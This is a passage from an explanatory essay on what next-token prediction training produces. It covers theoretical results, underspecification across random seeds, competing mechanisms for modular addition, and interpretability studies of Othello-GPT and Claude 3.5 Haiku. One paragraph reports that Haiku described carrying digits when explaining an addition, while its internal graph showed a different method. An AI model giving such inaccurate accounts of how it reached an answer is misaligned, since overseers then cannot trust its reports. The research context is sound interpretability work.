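In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky defended a narrower claim, that being human isn't enough to solve the model's task. Christiano and Kulveit accept this claim, and it is enough to answer the argument for a human ceiling. The prediction that models will think in alien ways needs more support than the difficulty of the task. Kulveit is right that how models think depends on which methods a network of a given design can carry out with few resources, and those may sometimes be human methods.

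### Text that shows its working

The chain rule does not establish whether a network could learn the right next-token probabilities. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that, in one idealised setting, even a very simple linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn a close approximation of any function that a computer can compute efficiently, given a suitable dataset for that function.

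A linear predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the earlier tokens and picks the highest. On its own, this method is too weak to determine whether exactly one of two bits, $a$ and $b$, is a 1. It can determine whether both are, because $a + b$ is greater than 1.5 only in that case. It can then write the result as a third token $c$, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Now $a + b - 2c$ is greater than 0.5 only when exactly one bit is a 1, so the predictor can give the right answer as the next token. Any efficient program breaks down into a manageable number of weighted sums like these, and the predictor can write out the result of each before the final answer.

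But the training text has to contain these intermediate results, which in the proof come from a linear predictor that already simulates the program. Malach says explicitly that the difficulty of learning hasn't disappeared. Suppose the answer depends on whether some unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. Methods based on gradient descent can need on the order of $2^n$ steps to learn this from inputs and answers alone, which is about a quadrillion steps for 50 bits. If the text includes the right intermediate results, the problem becomes easy to learn, and the number of intermediate tokens has to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

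Malach trained a fairly simple network to multiply four-digit numbers using text that spelled out the whole procedure. The network had 775 million parameters. Unlike the transformers behind current language models, it had no attention, the component that selects which earlier tokens to use. On 1,000 multiplications held back from training, it got 96.9 per cent exactly right. GPT-3.5, which had not been trained specifically for this task, got 1.2 per cent right on the same problems.

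The theorem is a good answer to anyone who thinks predicting tokens is too simple a task to produce real computation. It is much weaker evidence about models trained on the internet, because it guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists, and nobody can write that dataset for a problem nobody can solve. People also leave out much of their working when they write, as when a published proof omits the failed attempts that usually came before it.

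Malach's other experiment gives some support to the sceptics, because it suggests that even a very simple predictor can write fluent sentences. A linear model trained on simple children's stories often wrote grammatical and fairly coherent text. In one story, Alice is tired and decides to take a nap, so she puts a blanket on the ground and starts to cry.

### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether a predictor comes to model the source of its text. They generated the text themselves, so they knew exactly what the source was.

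One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown position and sees "01" can be sure that a random bit is next. After "10" there are two equally likely positions, one followed by a 0 and the other by a 1. So after either "01" or "10", the next token has an even chance of being 0 or 1. If it is 0, the token after that must be 0 following "010" but 1 following "100". A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same because they gave the same next-token forecast would have lost the information it needs to tell these cases apart.

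What the reader has to keep track of is a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the list of these probabilities and the next token is $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ lists the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

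The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The team calculated the points for all possible inputs and found that they form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They then trained a transformer on the tokens alone. For each input, they recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer and used linear regression to map these numbers onto the triangle. The mapped points formed the same fractal, which became sharper during training.

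A regression on 64 numbers might produce a fractal by accident, so the team fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and checked it on the other 80 per cent, where the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. A network that kept only its next-token forecasts would not need to represent these states differently. But the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the belief states, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The team found this pattern only when they combined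 the numbers from all the layers.

It isn't obvious that a transformer had to do this. To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network must keep all this information in the summary it carries forward, but a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear form. So the objective doesn't require this form, and gradient descent must have had some tendency towards it.

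The processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and the team did not test whether the network used its beliefs to make predictions. Later work has addressed some of these limitations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention could build up the pattern and reports that it also appears in recurrent networks. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on the joint output of two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks represented their beliefs about the two agents in separate places. The team then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different text would have produced, and the predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those that Bayes' rule requires. This is good evidence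 that the networks use the beliefs, although the replacement did not work for every process the team tried.

Language has far more hidden states than these processes, and no network could store a separate probability for every combination of them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied a small version of this problem. Their text came from five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. Treating the combination as a single system takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$. In the trained networks, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in internal activity.

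The team then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five processes interdependent, so a network that tracks them separately loses accuracy. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first. When the noise was strong, they used more dimensions later in training and recovered some of the lost accuracy. For a while, then, they used a simple model of the source instead of the one with the lowest loss.

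### How strong the pressure is

The argument from the loss describes a perfect predictor, but no real model predicts perfectly. A model with some remaining divergence has missed something, and we can't tell what from the size of the divergence alone. The same divergence could come from small errors on every token or large errors on a few.

Take the detective again. Solving the case saves 2.3 nats on one word, and a novel has very roughly 100,000 tokens. Suppose a skill saves 2.3 nats on one token in 100,000 across the whole training text. It then lowers the average loss by

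$$\frac{2.3}{100{,}000} = 0.000023 \text{ nats}$$

A skill that is needed once in 100,000 tokens and saves 2.3 nats each time lowers the average loss by only 0.000023 nats per token, too little to notice on a graph. A slightly better sense of where commas go, worth 0.001 nats on every token, would lower the average 43 times as much. But over a trillion tokens of training text, the rare skill is needed ten million times and saves 23 million nats in total.

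Neither figure measures how strongly training pushes the model towards the skill, because gradient descent updates the model one batch at a time. A batch in the OLMo 2 run contained about 2.1 million predictions, so around 21 of them would require the skill. These predictions would affect every update, and more strongly than most, because a bad prediction produces a large adjustment. Over a long training run, the adjustments can add up to a large change if they point in a consistent direction.

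Whether training produces a skill that would improve prediction depends on whether a partial version of the skill helps. In a detective novel, ruling out three of ten equally likely suspects raises the murderer's probability from 0.10 to 0.14 and reduces the loss on the name by 0.36 nats, so gradient descent can improve the skill gradually. Half of a method for factoring large numbers may be no better than none, in which case gradient descent has no slope to follow, however much the full method would reduce the loss. Training to predict the murderer's name also pushes the network towards shortcuts, such as learning which kinds of character mystery writers like to make guilty. Once a shortcut has achieved half the possible reduction in loss, learning to reason from the clues would reduce it by less.

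The next-token objective sets no low ceiling on capability. A system as able as the best human writers would still predict prime factors, unpublished results and the solutions to other people's mysteries imperfectly, so it could lower its loss by improving further. But the objective doesn't guarantee any particular capability. Whether a system acquires one depends on how often the text calls for it, whether the text shows the steps, how well a shortcut works and how much capacity the network has.

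Sutskever has become more cautious about what this kind of training can achieve. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still described pretraining data as the world "projected by people onto text". But he said the data will run out and current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

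## Why one objective can produce different systems

The next-token loss depends only on the probabilities that a network assigns, so two networks that assign the same probabilities throughout the training data have the same loss. This is true even if they work differently inside or would respond differently to text outside that data. Several different systems can satisfy the same objective equally well, which is called underdetermination.

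### Systems with the same loss

Let $S$ be the training data, made up of $n$ contexts $c$ with their next tokens $x$, and let $q_f(x \mid c)$ be the probability that system $f$ gives to $x$. The objective is

$$L(f) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(c,x)\in S} \ln q_f(x \mid c)$$

If $f$ and $g$ give the same probabilities for every pair in $S$, then $L(f) = L(g)$, so the objective does not favour either one.

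Suppose the data are all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, such as "27 + 58 = 85". One system stores a table with 10,000 rows and looks up each answer. Another adds the digits column by column and carries. Both give every correct answer a probability of 1, so both have a loss of zero. The table has no row for 123 + 456, while the system that carries answers 579. A third system adds the two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 200. No sum in the data exceeds 198, so this system also has a loss of zero, but its answer to 123 + 456 is 179.

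Developers usually test a model on data that they held back from training. If they train on 9,000 of the sums and test on the other 1,000, the table fails because it lacks those rows. The remainder rule passes, as carrying does, because the test sums come from the same range as the training sums. A system that counts up from the first number, one step at a time, gives the same answers as carrying for every pair of whole numbers, so no test of answers could tell those two mechanisms apart.

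In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Some of these predictors would also work on data from other sources, but a test on the held-out data can't identify them. Misleading data is a different problem. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink did help to predict the labels, so the best predictor for those photographs had to use it.

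The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $d$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/d$, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 10 and when $\beta$ is 1.2 and $d$ is 1. But if everyone starts out susceptible, about 30 per cent of people are infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $d$.

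The loss in next-token prediction is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so all perfect predictors give the same output in every context that can occur in the text. They can still differ in mechanism and in their outputs for contexts that never occur. Real networks can differ more, because two of them can have the same loss above the minimum but make their errors in different contexts.

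### Same test score, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model on the same sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of a small classifier that turns BERT's output into an answer.

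On new sentence pairs of the usual kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The team then tested them for shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. That assumption fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the models' scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19, while guessing would score 50.

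The models also had a lot in common. On average, any two agreed on about 93 per cent of the ordinary pairs. None scored above 4 per cent on passives, with pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Training had narrowed the possible outcomes considerably, but how a model handled swaps still depended on chance differences between training runs.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many low points that a network like BERT is about equally likely to reach, so small differences early in training decide where a run ends up. Later work fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their parameters. The two groups were essentially the same as those that would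 result from sorting the models by their scores on the word-overlap examples.

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT from scratch five times, each with a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random-number generator). They then fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The gap between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others.

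The same pattern appeared in image recognition. Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

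These networks are small by current standards (the BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained had 340 million parameters), but seeds also matter in newer experiments. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) examines how models resolve conflicting information in their input, using 25 training settings with three seeds each. In eight settings, models trained with different seeds leaned in different directions on a measure of their mechanism. The differences were large enough that the paper does not assign a mechanism to any individual setting.

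### Same pretraining loss, different results later

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, asked whether two networks with the same pretraining loss are equally useful afterwards. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human writing, so they generated text from an artificial grammar for which they could calculate it (3.196). They trained their networks to fill in blanked-out words, as BERT was trained to do. They then trained a linear classifier to identify hidden grammatical categories from each network's internal activity.

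| System | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical network whose internal activity consists only of the correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the worst results, because the ordinary network's activity contains grammatical information in a form that is easier to use than the probabilities. The adversarial network is weaker evidence about normal practice, because the team gave it an additional objective meant to spoil its later performance. It shows that a worse network can have nearly the same loss, but ordinary training found a better one.

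No real language model is known to be this close to its minimum, so it's unclear whether the effect matters outside artificial grammars. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Some models with similar pretraining losses performed differently on later tasks. In three of the five groups of models, a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse than one with a higher loss.

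There is also good evidence that a model's loss predicts much about its performance on other tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares Llama models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which have a very different design. Llama and Mamba models with similar losses on the same pretraining data also had similar losses on many other tasks. The choice of data made much more difference than the design. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which covers eight fully trained models, a lower loss generally went with higher accuracy on five benchmarks. The rankings by loss and by accuracy did not match exactly, but the paper warns that individual benchmark scores at this scale are too noisy for fine comparisons.

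For models trained on the same data, the loss is a good summary of general ability, but it can hide specific failures. The 100 BERT models had almost the same overall score, and nobody could have predicted from that score which of them would handle "The doctor visited the lawyer".

### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for differences in mechanism between networks that give the same answers. The networks did modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The researchers used 59 numbers, which gives only 3,481 possible questions, and studied networks that correctly answered every question held back from training. This left no unfamiliar inputs on which the networks' answers could differ.

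Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. In the method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, the network adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. The calculation relies on identities like

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

so the network has to multiply quantities that come from the two inputs.

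In the Pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, 8 and 5, and every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock all lie on the same line through its centre. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication.

The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which lies on every line. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the team restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, whereas a Clock network with three circles was still right every time.

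The score for the right answer should shrink as the midpoint gets closer to the centre if a network uses the Pizza method, but not if it uses the Clock method. When the team isolated a single circle in the network without normal attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Other researchers dispute that these are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one of the published Clock networks and found the same disc-shaped pattern in its first layer as in a Pizza network. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

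McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks all follow one abstract plan, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, groups of neurons in the networks each narrow down the answer in a different way, and together they single out the right one. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programs that run the same search algorithm but have different machine code, because one programmer used a linked list and the other a queue.

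This seriously challenges the best-known example of two networks learning different algorithms, but it doesn't make the networks identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a design that places the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, and its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They count the torus and the disc as the same family because flattening the torus gives the disc. Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. At a coarse enough level, carrying digits and counting up are also the same mechanism, since both are ways of adding.

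Differences are easy to find at a finer level. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that learned to tell whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate. The researchers replaced the activity of some hidden units with the activity that a different input produces, and looked for the smallest set of units that carried the odd-or-even information in more than 90 per cent of cases. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on the 90 per cent threshold, and a network can cross that threshold during training without any change in accuracy.

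*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews a study of related mathematical tasks in which networks consistently learned the same general algorithm but represented its parts differently depending on the random seed. It also cites work on tiny networks in which researchers found several valid explanations of a single network. So when two research teams describe different mechanisms, the difference may come partly from how they describe the networks.

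### What selects among the solutions

Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network with too few parameters to memorize all 10,000 rows of the addition table has to find another solution or get some sums wrong.

Training data can rule out a solution. Adding "150 + 150 = 300" to the 10,000 sums would give the remainder rule an infinite loss, because it answers 100 and gives 300 zero probability. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggested that training sets with a wider range of grammatical constructions would leave fewer ways to get a low loss while ignoring grammar.

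Architecture makes some solutions easier to reach. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a network could use attention, by mixing its normal attention pattern $M$ with a constant one $J$:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1 - \alpha) J$$

The networks behaved more like the Pizza at low values of $\alpha$ and more like the Clock at high values, as one would expect if attention does the multiplying. Wider networks needed a higher $\alpha$ to switch. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles a robust regularity in studies of modular addition, but only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks passed a strict test for them, and the share fell to between 6 and 12 per cent in networks with two to four layers.

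The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can also lead to one perfect solution rather than another. Liu and colleagues explain this through flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to its parameters barely increase the loss. Because text is partly unpredictable, individual batches keep pushing the parameters around even after the network has reached the minimum. Liu and colleagues proved that if the steps are very small and the perfect solutions form a smooth connected surface, these pushes move the network along that surface towards flatter regions.

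Their example is a language of balanced brackets in which the network has to fill in a missing bracket. The network can count opening and closing brackets, which takes two neurons, or fit the answers with many random neurons whose outputs largely cancel out. Both solutions can have zero loss, but the flattest solution is the one that counts brackets, and it also works on strings that aren't balanced. In the experiments with the artificial grammar, the ordinary network was flatter than the adversarial one, with a sharpness score of 8.0 against 19.3. But the proof is for plain gradient descent on random batches, while the experiments used AdamW, so it may not fully explain the results.

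Longer training can improve a model's performance on later tasks even after the pretraining loss has levelled off. In two of Liu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a later task rose by a further 1.6 and 4.0 per cent after that point. Larger networks also did better on later tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

Many researchers suspect that training generally favours simple solutions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the hypothesis that gradient descent tends to find structurally simple representations, which usually generalise well. But the simplest solution isn't always the intended one. The rule that sentences with the same words imply each other is simpler than English grammar, and many of the BERT models seem to have learned something like it.

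### Four senses of "determine"

The objective does not determine the system in the sense of fixing the result by itself. In the experiments with different seeds, systems trained with the same objective, data and architecture still behaved differently.

It could also mean that the objective fixes the result together with everything else in the training run. This is true if the computer performs the same operations each time. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, repeating a run with the same seed reproduced the model bit for bit. But in this sense the seed determines the system as much as the objective does, and a model's seed is no evidence that it can't reason.

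The weaker claim that the objective limits the result is clearly right. A network that assigns equal probability to every word can't have a low loss on English. The arguments about detectives and physics professors rely on this sense of "determine", because they infer that a system with a low enough loss must have captured whatever affects the text. These limits exclude bad predictors, so they would exclude reasoning only if reasoning made prediction worse.

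Finally, someone might mean that an observer who knows the objective can foresee what the system will be like. Whether the observer can do so depends on what else they know. Knowing only how BERT was trained, you could not have said how well the next copy would handle swapped subjects and objects. After testing 50 copies, you could have predicted a low score with a wide margin of error, even without understanding why. Even a completely fixed result can be hard to foresee, because running the training may be the only known way to find out what a particular seed will produce.

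The "only a next-token predictor" objection succeeds only if the objective alone rules out reasoning. A training run has a fixed outcome, and the objective rules out bad predictors, but neither fact shows that the objective rules out reasoning. The same distinctions apply to claims about a system's goals, since a single reward may be compatible with several different goals.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

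Separately trained networks often end up resembling each other, which is the strongest evidence for limits on the possible outcomes. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that images and texts are both projections of the same world, so networks that get better at modelling either should represent that world in increasingly similar ways. They expect larger models and more varied data to strengthen this convergence.

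Researchers can compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and checking whether the inputs that one represents as similar are also similar in the other. This works even for an image network and a language model, if the image network gets photographs and the language model gets their captions.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) helps explain the inconsistency. In vision and language models, the relations between inputs agreed well, both among close neighbours and across the whole set, and this agreement generally increased with model capacity. The agreement was much weaker under measures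 that required a closer match between distances. Two models can therefore represent the same inputs as neighbours while differing in the distances between them.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that they agree more in how they represent a problem than in how they reason about it. Most of the agreement was in the layers that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning tended to fail. Untrained networks were also more alike than trained ones, with an average similarity of 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

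The comparison with untrained networks is a good reason not to treat a similarity of 0.6 as proof that training made two networks alike. But the paper also attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data statistics, which seems too dismissive. The paper itself finds almost no similarity in the models' first layers and says that convergence emerges through learned transformations in the middle layers. And if the shared statistics come from facts about the world, they are what Huh and colleagues would expect networks to have in common.

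Strong convergence would make systems much more predictable. Researchers could study one network and expect most of their findings to hold for the next, whatever its random seed. The objective could still allow different solutions in principle, but this would matter less in practice because training would keep producing similar ones.

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks converge on similar representations even when their training objectives differ. If a network that learned to classify photographs and one that learned to predict words end up with similar representations, the explanation has to be something they share, such as the world that produced their data or a common inductive bias, rather than their different objectives. Such convergence would also count against the view that next-token prediction produces nothing but word statistics, since the language model would have converged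 with a system that had never processed a word.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour either. The 100 BERT models all started from the same pretrained network, but they differed in whether they classified "The doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer visited the doctor".

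## What researchers have found inside trained predictors

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have found representations of a game board, a planned rhyme and a running count of characters. If a language model's mechanism consisted only of word statistics, they should have found little besides associations between words. But they have also found collections of rules of thumb, and a network that predicts orbits extremely well without capturing the law behind them.

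### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers call the list of numbers that a network holds for a token at a given layer an activation, $h$. To find out whether it contains some fact, such as whether a story is set in the past, they can train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the fact from the numbers. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

They fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on some texts, then check the probe on others.

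A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network worked it out or uses it. Suppose an activation stored every move of a chess game so far. A probe complex enough to replay the game could work out where each piece stands, even if the network had never done so. Testing the same probe on an untrained network helps to rule this out. A network may also compute something as a by-product and never use it, and no probe can detect that.

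Researchers therefore also change the activation, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see what happens to the output. One method adds a multiple of a direction $v$ that they think stands for some concept:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If replacing "past" with "future" in this way turns the next words from "she walked" into "she will walk", later layers must be using that direction. This is much better evidence than a probe provides, because the hypothesis predicts one particular change, and random damage to the network would be more likely to produce nonsense than the correct future tense. Interventions can still mislead, because a large $\alpha$ can put the network into a state that no real text would cause, and a successful change doesn't rule out the network also having another way to compute the same answer.

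### A board inside a move predictor

The classic example is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs it traps in a line. One move can change the colour of discs far away, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer only on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and it was given no information about the rules or the board. The moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good. After training, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time. Othello has far too many possible games for memorization to explain this. The network also did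 almost as well on games with an opening move that the team had removed from its training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Next, they edited the activations until the probe's reading of one disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the edited board, with about 0.1 errors on average, compared with 2.7 without the edit. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

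Linear probes had done badly, with errors of about 20 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, rather than which are black or white, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. With those labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the researchers were looking for the wrong quantity.

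In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game Othello. They matched the models' representations to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

So Othello-GPT's mechanism isn't a record of which moves tend to follow which. But a network can represent the board accurately using a messy method. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by a group of interpretability researchers, presents evidence that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. Othello is also a tiny, closed system compared with the world people write about in English.

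### Intermediate steps and planned rhymes

Commercial language models are harder to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by building an approximation of it that replaces the neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of the 30 million correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace how features affect one another and draw the result as a graph. Because the graph describes the approximation, they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested it by changing activations in the original model.

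To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could do this by recalling a similar memorized sentence or by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph showed both a direct shortcut and a path through Texas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A memorized link between "Dallas" and "Austin" alone wouldn't produce this, because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas".

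The team then looked at how the model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, and they also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, which might seem likely because training scores one token at a time.

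The researchers repeated this with 25 other poems, activating features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The line ended with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. A couplet about moonlight, for example, ended with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the "grab it" couplet, making the same change at any token other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

This is strong evidence that a model which outputs one token at a time can prepare for a later one. Such planning also fits the training objective, because a poet's choice of rhyme affects the words that come before it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed planning in the rest, or the model may sometimes write without it. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models on rhyming and describes planning circuits similar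 to those in Haiku, so the finding doesn't rest on one model.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 indicates that the answer ends in 5. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph does not show that procedure. They think the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training data, and separately learned its own way of adding. A model's account of how it got an answer is therefore poor evidence of how it did so, whichever side of the debate the account seems to support.

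In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, did arithmetic by combining many simple heuristics rather than following a general algorithm. A small set of neurons accounted for most of the models' performance. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the probability of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because it ends in 8. Neither is enough to give 158, but many such neurons together can make it the most probable answer. When the team disabled the neurons for a particular pattern, accuracy fell most on problems with that pattern. In Pythia, another open model, the heuristics appeared early in training and remained its main method.

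Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, rather than by memorizing answers or following a general algorithm. Correct sums therefore don't prove that a model has learned what addition is. Unlike the method of carrying digits, the heuristics may fail wherever they don't overlap enough to single out one answer.

It doesn't support the claim about word statistics, though. There are a million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 999, and a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 responds to thousands of those pairs, including some that never occurred in the training text. Some of these rules also apply where no sum is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959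 plus 36, or 1995, but 1959 appears nowhere in the citation. When the team swapped in the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Counting characters to end a line

Many documents in a training set have a fixed line width, so a good predictor has to detect when a line is full. A person can see this, but a language model receives token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that a line is full.

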